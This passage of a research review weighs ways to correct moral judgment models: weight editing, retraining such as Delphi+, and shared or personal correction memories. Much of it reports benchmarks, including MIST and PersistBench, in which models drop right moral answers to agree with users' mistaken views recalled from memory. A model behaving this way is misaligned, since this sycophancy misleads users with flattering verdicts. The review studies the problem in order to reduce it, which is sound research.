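| Fine-tuning | 63% | 16% | 18% |
| LoRA | 100% | 86% | 93% |
| ROME | 100% | 27% | 79% |
| SERAC | 100% | 75% | 73% |
| IKE | 100% | 81% | 57% |

For moral corrections, the middle column of scores matters most, because users rarely describe the same deed in the same words. ROME nearly always succeeded with the original wording but failed on most rewordings of the action. It failed because it attaches the change to the last token of the action phrase, which the paraphrase replaces. For example, a ROME edit about "practising drums" might have no effect when a user writes "drum practice".

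IKE, the method most like a correction memory, was nearly as accurate as LoRA on reworded actions, and more accurate on the reworded actions in the utilitarian set (93% against 86%). It was much less accurate when only the verb changed. Ripa and Davies suggest that the methods differ in how they handle the relation between an action and its judgment, but they did not test this. IKE also depends on the model's ability to learn from examples in its input. GPT2-XL, a small and old model, is poor at this, so a newer model would probably narrow the gap.

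However, the scores appear to measure one edit at a time. If so, IKE never had to find the right entry among thousands, which is where MemPrompt and the Revision Transformer lose much of their accuracy. LoRA would have a different problem at that scale, because one small set of extra weights would have to hold many changes, some of them conflicting.

Some of the edits are also poor stand-ins for moral corrections. In one, a person who creates a special date list shows "redundancy" instead of "thoughtfulness". In another, funding wildlife conservation protects "tourism" instead of "biodiversity", though it could easily protect both. A model can learn to produce the new word without changing its judgment of whether the action is right, and none of the scores in the table measure whether that judgment changed.

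### Effects on other judgments

*CounterMoral* seems to contradict Madaan and colleagues' objection that model editing changes unrelated answers. For each edit, Ripa and Davies prepared ten "neighbourhood" prompts describing similar actions to which the old judgment should still apply. On these prompts, the average change in the model's word probabilities was below 0.003 for every method.

This is weak evidence that the edits were harmless. Ripa and Davies first tested whether the model's answers had stayed the same, but every method got identical scores, so they measured changes in probability instead. A specific word such as "autonomy" may have a tiny probability both before and after an edit, in which case the measured change is also tiny. They acknowledge that both the prompts and the measure were limited.

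*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) found the opposite. It used editing to steer AI agents toward kindness or harm in particular moral scenarios. The edits worked in those scenarios, but they could also cause broad and lasting changes in the agents' moral choices elsewhere. Some kinds of moral judgment were more sensitive to editing than others.

A stored correction can also distort other judgments, but only where the retriever selects it. Developers can list those cases by checking which entries the system retrieved, while a side effect of changing the weights could appear in any judgment.

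### Delphi+ and retraining on corrections

Delphi's developers tried the most thorough option, collecting corrections and retraining the model. They took 78,131 questions that the public had submitted to the Delphi website. About 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 concerned race, and 30,000 concerned other social identities such as religion and nationality, with some overlap. The rest were common questions of all kinds. Annotators saw each question with Delphi's answer and corrected any answers they thought were wrong.

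At least three people judged each question, producing about 200,000 question-answer pairs. The developers kept all of them, including answers that contradicted each other. They then trained a new model, Delphi+, on these pairs and the Norm Bank. They trained it in the same way as Delphi, apart from small changes to the data format that made no difference in a pilot test.

This is closer to real feedback than MemPrompt's simulation, because the questions came from the public and human annotators judged the answers. But the people who asked the questions did not correct the answers. The annotators may also have accepted some doubtful answers because they saw Delphi's verdict before giving their own.

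Jiang and colleagues measured the effect with the same human rights statements they had used to test Delphi for bias. The table shows how often each model failed to affirm a right.

| Statements | Delphi | Delphi+ |
|---|---|---|
| All groups, "have the right" | 1.30% | 0.68% |
| All groups, "should have the right" | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| Groups defined by wealth or class, "have the right" | 6.07% | 2.02% |
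| Religious groups, "have the right" | 0.22% | 0.44% |

The overall error rate fell by almost half, from about 105 errors on the 8,094 "have the right" statements for Delphi to about 55 for Delphi+. The worse result for religious groups may come from a single additional error, but retraining can make a model worse at cases it used to get right.

Adding 200,000 judgments did not change accuracy on the Norm Bank, which consists mostly of ordinary situations. This is not very surprising, because the new data was chosen to reduce bias against social groups. Annotators had corrected some answers, but the paper does not report how many of those Delphi+ then got right. That would be the most useful number for someone choosing between a memory and retraining.

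Large-scale training seems to achieve more than a small memory. Delphi chose the right label out of three 80.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% for GPT-3 with MemPrompt's category corrections. The comparison is rough, because the two tests used different selections from the data, and uneven, because Delphi learned from well over a million examples while GPT-3 had at most a few hundred corrections. A fair test would give the same corrections to a memory and to a training run, then compare the two models on new situations. *CounterMoral* does this for single edits, but nobody seems to have done it with a realistic collection of moral corrections.

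Friedrich and colleagues see the memory and weight updates as complementary. If the memory lacks a suitable entry, a user can add one. If the search misses an existing entry, or the model doesn't use the entry it receives, further corrections won't help much and developers may have to train the retriever or the model. Friedrich and colleagues also argue that users should not be able to override some basic moral values through the memory, and that changing those values should require a deliberate update to the weights.

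### Why stronger models may gain less

T0 got 37% of its questions wrong, so almost any relevant entry was likely to help. Han and colleagues' results are a better guide to newer models, although the models they tested date from 2024. They built a store of 2,000 rules of thumb from posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly, then used IREA to retrieve rules for 1,466 stories from Scruples. Unlike in their main experiment, nobody had written a rule for any of these stories, so the store was more like one that users might build up over time.

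| Model | No rule | One rule | Five rules | Ten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 57.8% | 62.9% | 65.4% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 63.0% | 66.7% | 67.5% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% | 66.4% | 71.4% | 72.0% |

The two weaker models improved with every number of rules shown here. GPT-4o-mini, the strongest, became 4.4 points less accurate with one rule. Its best result was only 1.3 points (19 stories) above its score with no rule, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

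GPT-4o-mini could use good rules, scoring 86% when Han and colleagues gave it the rule written for each story. The problem was that a rule on the right topic can point to the wrong verdict. In one failure from the main experiment, a person secretly reads a partner's messages to an ex. The search returned a rule about leaving someone who repeatedly violates your privacy, and the model judged the snooping "right". With ten rules, the model is more likely to get one that fits, which may be why the loss disappeared.

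A simple calculation shows why this gets worse as models improve. Suppose every case receives an entry. Let *b* be the model's accuracy without entries, *g* the share of its wrong answers that the entries fix, and *h* the share of its right answers that they spoil. The change in accuracy is then

(1 − *b*) · *g* − *b* · *h*

The memory raises accuracy only if *h*, the share of right answers it spoils, is less than *g* × (1 − *b*)/*b*, where *g* is the share of wrong answers it fixes and *b* is the model's accuracy without it. If the memory fixes 80% of wrong answers, the limit on *h* is 47% for T0, which starts at 63% accuracy, and 33% for GPT-4o-mini, which starts at 70.7%. *Recalling Too Well* reports that GPT-5.2, a more recent OpenAI model, correctly answers 94.8% of moral questions on which people largely agree. At that accuracy, the limit is 4.4%.

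The assumption that entries fix 80% of wrong answers is realistic in favorable conditions. In one experiment in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated users expressed correct moral views in a conversation, and the model later answered a question on the same issue. Of the questions it had first got wrong, it then got 72–87% right. However, these percentages are based on very few questions, because at an initial accuracy of 94.8%, only about ten of the 200 moral questions would have been wrong. The experiment also didn't test whether a correction carries over to a different situation, which is the hardest thing to achieve with a correction memory.

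The calculation also assumes that the retriever supplies entries for every case, including the many that a strong model would get right alone. A similarity threshold makes it less likely that those cases receive entries. Storing entries only for situations the model misjudged also helps, because the retriever then tends to select them where the model is weak.

Entries can also help a strong model if they contain something it doesn't know. In Han and colleagues' other dataset, NormAd, the model judges whether behavior in a story is acceptable in a particular country. With one rule retrieved by IREA, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 80.1% to 95.3%, a slightly larger gain than either weaker model's. The task was easier because the store contained a rule for every story. Even so, a correction about local customs, such as one for Delphi's mistake about eating with the left hand in India, probably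 helps a current model more than a reminder that lying is wrong.

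## Mistaken corrections and what storage does to them

MemPrompt and the Revision Transformer improved by using corrections that came from datasets and were nearly all right. Real users will give worse corrections. One might insist that practising drums at 3 a.m. is fine, which is a mistake. Another might rightly reply "no, that's wrong" when the model calls drumming at 12:30 p.m. rude, but give no reason that the model could apply to other cases, such as playing a trumpet. A third might correctly explain that midday noise is fine unless a neighbor works nights, but the system might store only "user thinks noise is fine", which is nearly as bad an entry as the one about 3 a.m.

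### How noisy real feedback is

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* used a language model to decide whether each user complaint in a set of real chatbot conversations should apply to every future user who asks the same question. The model decided that 47.9% should. Many of the others were matters of taste, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. A human annotator checked 165 of these decisions and agreed with 86%. Personal complaints do no harm in a personal memory and may even be its most useful entries, but about half of all the complaints in this sample would not belong in a shared memory.

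The same paper measures how much less effective feedback is when it is vague. The researchers planted errors in answers to programming, mathematics and logic questions, then asked two models to improve the answers using feedback of varying detail. The table shows how often the planted error disappeared.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
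| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Even a bare "that's wrong" helped a little. It might help more with a moral verdict, because if the only choices are "okay" and "wrong", rejecting one gives the other. But a bare objection settles only the case at hand, and a correction memory has to contain something that applies to later cases.

With real complaints, feedback raised the share of fixed problems from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. These figures are less reliable than those in the table because the language model that judged whether each problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators on real complaints (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On the planted errors, kappa was 0.81.

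A system that collects corrections from ordinary conversation also has to detect them. Liu and colleagues labeled every user message in 109 chatbot conversations by hand, then had GPT-4o-mini do the same. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A newer model would probably do better, but a "correct this verdict" button would avoid the problem.

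Neither study measured how often complaining users were mistaken, which matters most for a moral judgment model. Researchers have instead measured how much damage mistaken users do.

### Conversations with a mistaken user

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. With a memory, the user doesn't have to be arguing at the time, because a view from an old conversation can come back with a new question. *Recalling Too Well* tests this memory-induced sycophancy with a benchmark called MIST, whose moral part has 200 questions. The researchers, at the company Writer, made each one as follows:

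1. They took a story from Moral Stories, a 2021 dataset in which each story has a situation, a norm, a moral action and an immoral action. Its creators had left out norms that Social Chemistry 101's contributors marked as controversial or seldom accepted, so the right answer is one that most people share.
2. A language model invented a user with a belief that could lead someone to choose the immoral action.
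3. Two copies of a language model played the user and an assistant, with up to four messages each. The user held to the belief, and the assistant politely corrected it.
4. A commercial memory system read the conversation and extracted short notes from it.
5. The model under test received the notes and chose between the two actions.

For comparison, the model also answered with no history at all and with the full conversation in its input. The measure of sycophancy is

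*P*(*y* = *w* | *y*₀ = *r*)

Here *r* is the right answer, *w* is the wrong answer that the user's belief favors, *y*₀ is the model's answer with no history, and *y* is its answer with the notes or conversation. The measure is the share of initially right answers that switch to *w*. GPT-5.2 got about 190 of the 200 questions right with no history. With notes from the memory system Mem0, about 78 of those answers (41%) switched.

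| What the model received | GPT-5.2, accuracy | GPT-5.2, sycophancy | Sycophancy, range over five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 94.8% | 1.0% | |
| Full conversation | 89.7% | 5.7% | 1.6–16.2% |
| Notes from Zep | 78.6% | 18.1% | 15.9–31.8% |
| Notes from MemOS | 62.3% | 34.3% | 22.3–61.1% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 55.7% | 41.2% | 40.2–69.8% |

With Mem0, GPT-5.2 was right only slightly more than half the time on questions that it had almost always answered correctly. Among the five models, which also included Qwen 3.5 and MiniMax 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in every row and Kimi K2.5 had the highest.

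Science questions were much less affected. GPT-5.2's sycophancy on them was 1.1% with the full conversation and at most 3.7% with notes. A model can check a claim about momentum against the physics it learned in training, but it may treat a user's stated moral view as a preference to respect, especially when the question is about how to act. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

The conversations are synthetic, and the simulated users are unusually stubborn. When the researchers asked people to rate 50 of the moral conversations, a majority found 38 at least partly realistic, compared with 47 of 50 real chats. The questions are also about the same situation the user had discussed, whereas a correction memory would often retrieve an entry for a case that is only similar, where the effect might be smaller.

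Two other benchmarks from 2026 had similar results. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *PersistBench* a median failure rate of 97% for memory-induced sycophancy across 18 models. They searched automatically for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so this can't be the rate in ordinary use. The result suggests instead that almost every model has this weakness on some inputs. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed a single mistaken memory before factual questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, though the memory was only a passing remark, such as "my school taught me that the Great Wall is visible from space".

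### What the notes leave out

*Recalling Too Well* traces most of the damage to the extraction step. Mem0 reduced each moral conversation to an average of 1.3 notes totaling 47 tokens. The notes came mainly from the user's messages, so they kept the user's belief and dropped the assistant's explanation of why it was wrong.

The researchers checked this by having the assistant agree with everything the mistaken user said in one version and firmly disagree in another. With Mem0, this made almost no difference to GPT-5.2's later sycophancy (43.7% and 42.1%). With Zep, which also stores what the assistant says, disagreement lowered sycophancy from 24.8% to 15.7%.

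Sycophancy fell much more when the simulated user gave in to the firm assistant, from 42.1% to 6.9% with Mem0 and from 31.0% to 5.8% with MemOS. A script made these users admit the error and restate the correct view, so Mem0 could keep ignoring the assistant's messages and still store the right belief.

Extraction explains only part of the sycophancy. When the researchers gave the model the full conversation with the wording that normally introduces memories, sycophancy was 21.4%, compared with 12.6% when they used a minimal prompt. Presenting text as something remembered about the user evidently encourages the model to go along with it. Keeping the whole conversation can also reduce accuracy, at least for small models. In a test by Xiang and colleagues, it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on factual questions from 49.1% to 30.6%.

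MemPrompt avoids some of this because it stores the user's words as typed. But it discards the model's verdict and understanding statement, so an entry doesn't record what the user was objecting to. In the blender example, GPT-3's reading of the question as one about authority was defensible, but a later reader couldn't tell from the entry that this reading had ever been an option.

### How many mistakes a memory can absorb

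A memory passes on correct views as well as mistaken ones. In the previous section's experiment with simulated users who held the right view, Mem0's notes corrected about 87% of GPT-5.2's wrong moral answers, so the model seems to follow the notes whether or not they are true.

Extending the earlier formula for a memory's effect gives an estimate of when mistaken corrections cancel the benefit. As before, *b* is the model's accuracy without a memory, while *g* and *h* are now the chances that a right correction repairs a wrong verdict and that a mistaken one spoils a right verdict. If users correct a share *c* of the wrong verdicts and mistakenly dispute a share *m* of the right ones, the change in accuracy when the same situations come up again is

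(1 − *b*) · *c* · *g* − *b* · *m* · *h*

Out of 1,000 verdicts, GPT-5.2 would get about 52 wrong. Suppose users correct half of those. With *g* at 0.87, the memory repairs about 23 verdicts. If users also dispute 6% of the 948 right verdicts, they add about 57 mistaken entries, and with *h* at 0.41 these spoil about 23 verdicts. The new errors cancel out the repairs, even though users were about eight times as likely to object to a wrong verdict as to a right one.

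A memory can contain far more mistaken corrections and still help if the model is weaker. At T0's accuracy of 63%, with the same *g* and *h*, it would still help if users disputed right verdicts as often as they corrected wrong ones. A strong model's verdicts are mostly right, so most of the objections users could make would be mistaken. Developers who add a correction memory to a current model therefore need to filter what goes into it, which mattered much less in 2022.

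### Three changes to the memory system

*Recalling Too Well* tries three ways of making Mem0 less harmful. It also measures factual recall on a separate long-conversation test to see whether the changes make the memory less useful.

| Change to Mem0 | Sycophancy, moral | Accuracy, moral | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 56.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 69.5% | 72.6% |
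| Assistant's messages included in extraction | 20.3% | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| Summary of the conversation in place of notes | 12.8% | 83.0% | 75.7% |

The warning is the easiest change to make, but it was the only one that lowered recall. It might also make a model disregard good moral corrections, which a test of factual recall wouldn't detect.

To get Mem0 to take in the assistant's messages, the researchers relabeled them as the user's. The resulting notes often attributed both the mistake and its correction to the user, as if one person held two conflicting views. The researchers present the relabeling as an experiment and don't recommend it for real use. They would prefer a version that records who said what.

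Summaries worked best. Their length made little difference, which suggests that shortening the conversation is harmless if both sides of it are kept. But the summaries provide no way to reconcile new information with old, so they would probably get worse as contradictory claims piled up. Even with summaries, sycophancy was about twice as high as with the full conversation.

Another option would be to predict which notes will do harm and leave those out. The researchers trained DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, to predict from the question, the notes or both whether GPT-5.2 would abandon a right answer. Given one harmful and one harmless case picked at random, most versions of the classifier would rank the harmful one as riskier less than 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The classifier did somewhat better with Mem0's moral notes alone, but not with the other system or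 on science. The researchers concluded that the notes contain too little information for such a filter. That may be too pessimistic, since the classifier and the benchmark were both small, and a stronger model that knows something about morality might recognize a bad principle in the notes.

### What an entry should keep

Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, asks whether a model can still recover from an error after a memory system has condensed the conversation. In one example, a customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each. A planted remark gives the pens subtotal as $27, and the model calculates a total of $55 instead of $46. In a new session, the model receives only a short note about the purchase and a message that the pens subtotal is wrong.

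Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 found the right total 99–100% of the time when the note contained the list of items. They never found it when the note contained only the wrong total, and padding the note with extra text didn't help. Both models declined to answer when the note was empty, but when it contained the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer 17% of the time and Grok 57%, so a note with the wrong total was worse than an empty one.

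Four other models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined to answer in both cases when they were allowed to. When the answer had to be a number, they returned the old $55-type error in 72–100% of cases. This is relevant to moral judgment models, which usually have to choose from a fixed list of verdicts, such as "good", "okay" or "bad", and so can't reply that the entry doesn't give them enough information.

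A correction memory should therefore store the situation, the user's own words and the reason, not only the verdict. The system can't adjust an entry that reads "drums at 12:30: okay" when someone points out that a neighbor works nights. The comparison with arithmetic has limits, because two people can read the same full description and reach different verdicts, which doesn't happen when they correctly add up the same list of prices. A complete entry at least lets them see what they disagree about.

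Whether a model uses a correction depends on its wording as well as its content. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, gave Llama 3.1 8B a long text with one outdated fact, followed by an update. The model then had to answer a question by combining the updated fact with another one. It used the update about 34% of the time when the update was an ordinary sentence, and over 92% of the time when the update repeated the question it was meant to answer.

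Shepard then put a false answer in the update that repeated the question. The model adopted it 87.7% of the time and never gave the true answer. It apparently responded to the match between the update and the question, regardless of whether the update was plausible. These results come mainly from one small model released in 2024 and concern invented facts that the model could not check.

Correction memories happen to use the effective wording. The Revision Transformer's entries put the answer right after a question much like the new one, and MemPrompt's begin with "This question is about". If Shepard's result carries over to moral verdicts, this format makes good corrections work but makes mistaken ones nearly as effective. The result also suggests that when a user revises a correction, the system should replace the old entry. If it only adds the new correction in an ordinary sentence, the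 model may well keep following the old one.

### Corrections that a program can check

In some fields, a system can test a correction before saving it. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *MIRA* for database queries written in SQL. Suppose a past correction to a query about customers made three changes: it removed duplicates, left out customers with no orders, and left out inactive customers. If a new query has only the problem with duplicates, applying the whole correction would wrongly drop customers from the list.

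MIRA therefore splits each correction into individual changes. It undoes one change at a time, runs the query with and without that change, and has a language model judge from the results whether the original request called for the change. MIRA stores each change that passes as a separate entry. Before reusing an entry, it also checks the new query and the database to see whether the same error is present.

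On 1,785 test queries, MIRA repaired 261 of the 655 wrong answers and spoiled 18 of the 1,130 right ones. The best competing method repaired almost as many (247) but spoiled 80. In a smaller test of 371 queries, MIRA repaired 42 answers and spoiled 3. When the researchers replaced its check before reuse with selection by similarity, which MemPrompt and the Revision Transformer rely on, it still repaired 40 but spoiled 14.

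MIRA starts from corrections already known to be right, so its tests establish what a correction does and where it applies. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) also tests whether the correction works. When an AI agent's action fails, the system proposes up to four small edits, tries each from a copy of the original state, and stores an edit only if the result improves. For example, a query for people aged "at least 18" may mistakenly use "> 18". The system tries "≥ 18", checks the result, and saves the edit with the condition that the request must include the boundary value.

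With the checks, the memory raised two agents' average scores by 18.5 and 8.2 points. When the system stored untested suggestions instead, the gains were 5.2 and 2.1 points. Storing conditions also reduced harm on tasks that resembled an old one but needed a different answer, such as a request for people "strictly above 18". The memory did harm in 11.8% of these cases with the conditions and 34.2% without them.

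A program can confirm that the condition "≥ 18" returns the eighteen-year-olds, but no comparable procedure can confirm a moral verdict such as "midday drumming is okay." Some corrections contain facts that someone could verify, like where the neighbors' bedroom is, but verifying them doesn't test the principle that connects the bedroom's location to the verdict.

A moral memory could adopt two features of these systems that don't depend on running anything. A user's objection often contains several reasons, which the system could store as separate entries. Each entry could also state when it applies, for instance to noise in the middle of the day when nobody nearby is asleep. In the dinner examples, the anniversary correction could be limited to speakers who haven't betrayed their partner, so the system wouldn't apply it to the speaker who cheated. This would work only if somebody thought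 to include that condition.

### What can stand in for a test

The closest substitute is agreement among several people. If each of three raters judges a correction wrongly one time in ten, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8% of cases. Moral errors are rarely independent, because people who grew up in the same place tend to share them, so the real figure would be higher. Raters would still catch most mistaken users of the kind in MIST, whose questions come from norms that people widely accept. On a question where people are divided, a vote only reveals which side has more raters. The check also takes time. A system could apply a correction immediately for the user who wrote it and wait for the raters before sharing it with everyone.

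Checking a new correction for consistency with other entries takes less work. The retriever can find similar entries, and a language model can judge whether they conflict with the correction. Pu and colleagues have a similar rule, which checks for duplicate or conflicting advice before saving a record. For moral corrections, though, a conflict is weak evidence of a mistake. Killing a bear to save a child and killing one to please a child deserve opposite verdicts, but a careless check would treat the second entry as an error. Rejecting every conflicting entry would also preserve old mistakes, because the memory would reject any later entry that corrected them. The model shouldn't settle the conflict by judging the case again either, because, as with re-deciding stored cases, this would bring back the verdict the user had objected to.

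But a conflict is a good reason to check with the user. The system could show the exact text it is about to store beside the conflicting entry and ask whether both can be right. The user who mentioned the neighbor on night shifts would see at once that "user thinks noise is fine" is not what they said. Someone who had only replied "that's wrong" could add what the problem is or, better, how to fix it. In the experiment with planted errors, naming the problem added 3 to 6 percentage points over a bare objection, and explaining the fix added 6 to 21.

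Asking again is less likely to change a mistaken user's mind. The large effect of retractions in *Recalling Too Well* came from simulated users instructed to give in, and real people often don't. Users also find frequent questions disruptive, so a system would have to limit them to entries that conflict with others or would affect many people. If the user still disagrees after the model objects, the system can at least store the objection with the correction, so the next model to read the entry gets both.

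## Corrections from users who disagree or mean harm

The mistaken users in the previous section held views that most people reject. Other users sincerely disagree with a verdict, and people may be evenly divided over it. A few object because they want the system to give bad verdicts. A correction memory therefore needs a way to decide whom each entry should affect and which entries to refuse.

### Situations without an accepted verdict

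*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collected 626,714 judgments on 32,766 anecdotes from r/AmItheAsshole. In one, the writer tells a door-to-door salesperson "Sorry, not interested" and closes the door before the salesperson can speak. A friend thinks this was rude, but the writer thinks it saved time for both the writer and the salesperson. All seven forum members who judged the case blamed the salesperson. If the friend asked a moral judgment model about the case and it answered "it's okay", the friend would probably object, and the memory would then store one person's view as a correction.

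Forum users disagreed about many other anecdotes. Lourie and colleagues treat such disagreement as something a model should predict. They point out that a predicted probability of 50% can mean either that the model has too little information to predict what people think or that it confidently predicts an even split. To distinguish these cases, they had a model predict how likely each possible split was. A correction gives the model new information in the first case, but if people really are split, it only adds one more opinion to either side.

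*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used later posts from the same forum, with about 32 judgments on each of 1,618 dilemmas. In 324 of them, the larger side had no more than about 60% of the judgments. That doesn't show how common divided cases are, because the dataset contains nearly equal numbers of dilemmas at each level of agreement. The ten models tested matched people well only where people largely agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, even the best models often kept giving one verdict, usually "acceptable". Nearly half the forum would consider that verdict an error, and any of those people could store a correction.

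People often have this kind of disagreement even when they agree on the facts. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people judged 100 everyday dilemmas. They agreed almost perfectly on what would benefit the person described (kappa of 0.92), but much less on which action was right (0.32 to 0.36), even with the consequences written out. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of public "canceling", reports a similar gap, with agreement of 0.501 on stance and 0.222 on moral acceptability. Adding a sentence of context to an entry would not resolve disagreements like these.

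A system might ask users how many people share their view and keep the less popular corrections private. Forbes and colleagues asked their annotators a question like this about each rule of thumb. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* measures how consistent the answers were on the 400 rules with 50 annotators each, using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the disagreement among the annotators and *D*ₑ is the disagreement that random answers would produce. Alpha is 1 for full agreement and about 0 for random answers. The annotators scored −0.032. Alpha can be low even when the answers are similar, such as when nearly everyone thinks nearly every rule is popular. But the score suggests that people can't reliably tell widely accepted rules from less accepted ones, so a single user's estimate would be unreliable.

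Most of the dataset's 292,000 rules had only one annotator, so the "correct" answers that MemPrompt's simulated user supplied were probably often one person's opinion.

### Whom a correction should affect

An entry can affect the user who wrote it only, the members of a community, or everyone who uses the system. Madaan and colleagues tested MemPrompt with one user at a time, but they describe a correction as applying when "the same or a different user" asks something similar, so the memory is shared. They recognize that real users would store incompatible entries and that some corrections might suit only a cluster of similar users, but they leave both problems to later work.

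Friedrich and colleagues argue that no single dataset can satisfy a whole population, so they propose one shared language model with a separate memory for each language or cultural group. Eventually, they would add a hub where people can plug in their own memory or build one with others. They also see this as a way to return some power from a few technology companies to users.

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong without this separation in other kinds of AI system, when several users share a memory and nobody means harm. In one example, a user asks a hospital database how many patients there were "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months. Someone else later asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets the count for the past 12 months instead, without any warning. In three datasets, conventions like this changed 57–71%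 of later users' results. The rate in ordinary use should be lower, because the researchers wrote the conventions themselves and paired them with tasks the conventions could affect.

Yang and colleagues then had a language model remove personal conventions from each interaction before storing it. This reduced the rate from 57% to 6% in a workplace chat system, but only from 71% to 33% in one of the hospital datasets, where the stored items also included program code. The method suits moral corrections less well, because if the friend's entry is "it's rude not to let people introduce themselves", the whole entry is a personal convention and removing it would leave nothing to store.

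Keeping users' entries apart is technically easier. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests with synthetic users in which any one of three measures could stop the system from returning one user's entries to another: separate stores, a search limited to the user's own entries, or an ownership check after the search.

The first objection to personal memories is that they can entrench harmful views. Suppose a user thinks it is fine to read a partner's messages in secret and stores that as a correction. The system will then approve of the snooping whenever it comes up, and no one else's entries will correct it. A defender of personal memory can reply that the user already held this view, and that people stop consulting a system that keeps giving verdicts they reject. But the partner, who has no say in what the memory contains, could still be worse off if the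 system encourages the snooping.

Another objection is that personal memories can lead to unequal treatment. For example, two managers might use the same model to judge whether an employee may miss a shift for a religious holiday. If one has stored the principle that work comes first and the other that religious duties do, employees with identical requests would get different answers. Managers already differ in this way without software, and a shared memory would make treatment equal only by imposing one answer on everyone. This is a reasonable defense of personal memories when the model only gives private advice. It is much weaker when the verdict helps decide what happens to someone else, because employees can fairly expect their employer to apply one standard. A personal memory therefore seems better suited to advice than to decisions about other people.

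Personal memories also fill slowly. The gain from a memory is the share of situations that match an entry multiplied by how much a match helps. Suppose 1,000 users store ten corrections each, and together these 10,000 entries match 60% of new situations, while one user's ten entries match 2%. If a match raises accuracy by 26 points, as it did for T0, the shared memory adds almost 16 points and the personal one about half a point. Personal entries may help more than this estimate suggests, because people tend to ask repeatedly about the same parts of their lives.

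A community memory is a compromise, and people seem able to recognize local norms. For *ScopeBench* (2026), three annotators checked whether each of 3,323 norms was universal or specific to a culture, and they were unanimous on 97.4%. However, they only had to accept or reject an existing label, and the benchmark includes only norms whose label at least two of them accepted. Members of a community also disagree with each other. All of Social Chemistry 101's annotators lived in the United States, so a memory for Americans would contain many of the same conflicts as a memory for everyone.

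### An example of two incompatible entries

Suppose that the friend and the writer from the salesperson anecdote both use the system and store these entries:

- **The friend's entry:** "Shutting the door in a salesperson's face. It's rude not to let people introduce themselves."
- **The writer's entry:** "Saying 'not interested' and closing the door on a salesperson. Turning them down quickly saves everyone time."

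Someone now asks about hanging up on a telemarketer mid-sentence. Suppose the question's similarity is 0.90 to the friend's entry and 0.89 to the writer's, both above the threshold of 0.875, and that the model follows whatever single entry it receives. The table shows the verdicts.

| Scope | If the friend asks | If the writer asks | If a third user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | "It's rude" | "It's okay" | The model's own verdict |
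| Community, with the friend and the writer in different ones | "It's rude" | "It's okay" | Depends on the user's community |
| Shared, with only the closest entry added | "It's rude" | "It's rude" | "It's rude" |
| Shared, with both entries added | The model chooses | The model chooses | The model chooses |

In the third row, the friend's view applies to everyone because of a 0.01 difference in similarity, which reflects only how the two people worded the situation. The Revision Transformer would normally work this way, and a slightly different question could reverse the result. If the model receives both entries, the outcome again depends on its own judgment. If the friend and the writer belong to the same community, that community's memory has the same problem as a shared one.

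Madaan and colleagues suggest a component that would combine several related entries into new feedback for the current case. They expect it to reduce the effect of any one bad entry, but they did not build it. With these two users, it might produce something like "be brief but polite", which is sensible advice but doesn't reflect either user's view.

The system could also report that people disagree. Russo and colleagues show that models can estimate such splits fairly well when asked about each dilemma many times, each time with instructions to weigh a different set of values drawn from people's own explanations. The average gap between the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts and the human share fell from 22 percentage points to 8, and on the most divided dilemmas from 31 to 5. This takes many queries per dilemma, but the friend and the writer would both learn that some people disagree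 with them.

### Rules from laws, textbooks and companies

Developers can avoid users' disagreements by filling the memory with established rules. *Align on the Fly* (2023) describes a system with 957,778 of them, of which 953,747 are legal rules from two national databases of Chinese law. The 4,031 moral rules come from three places:

- Middle-school textbooks for the Chinese subject Morality and Law supplied 655 rules, such as advice to support others in difficulty.
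- Guidelines from 57 companies and associations supplied 2,376 professional rules. One, from the financial company S&P Global, concerns accepting gifts.
- NormBank, a dataset of norms for particular situations, supplied 1,000 examples with human labels. GPT-4 explained why each behavior fitted its label, and the developers stored the explanation as a rule.

The retriever works much like the Revision Transformer's. For legal questions, the system also looks for a place name and searches only national law and the laws of that place. This is a working form of community memory, made easier because laws, unlike most moral rules, specify where they apply.

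The researchers tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The table shows the accuracy of four of them on the three moral tests, with and without retrieved rules.

| Model | School morality | Social norms | Professional ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.6% → 86.4% | 56.1% → 56.6% | 96.6% → 97.7% |
| ChatGPT | 64.4% → 63.4% | 52.5% → 53.6% | 90.9% → 93.2% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 48.7% → 53.6% | 38.5% → 49.9% | 89.4% → 92.1% |
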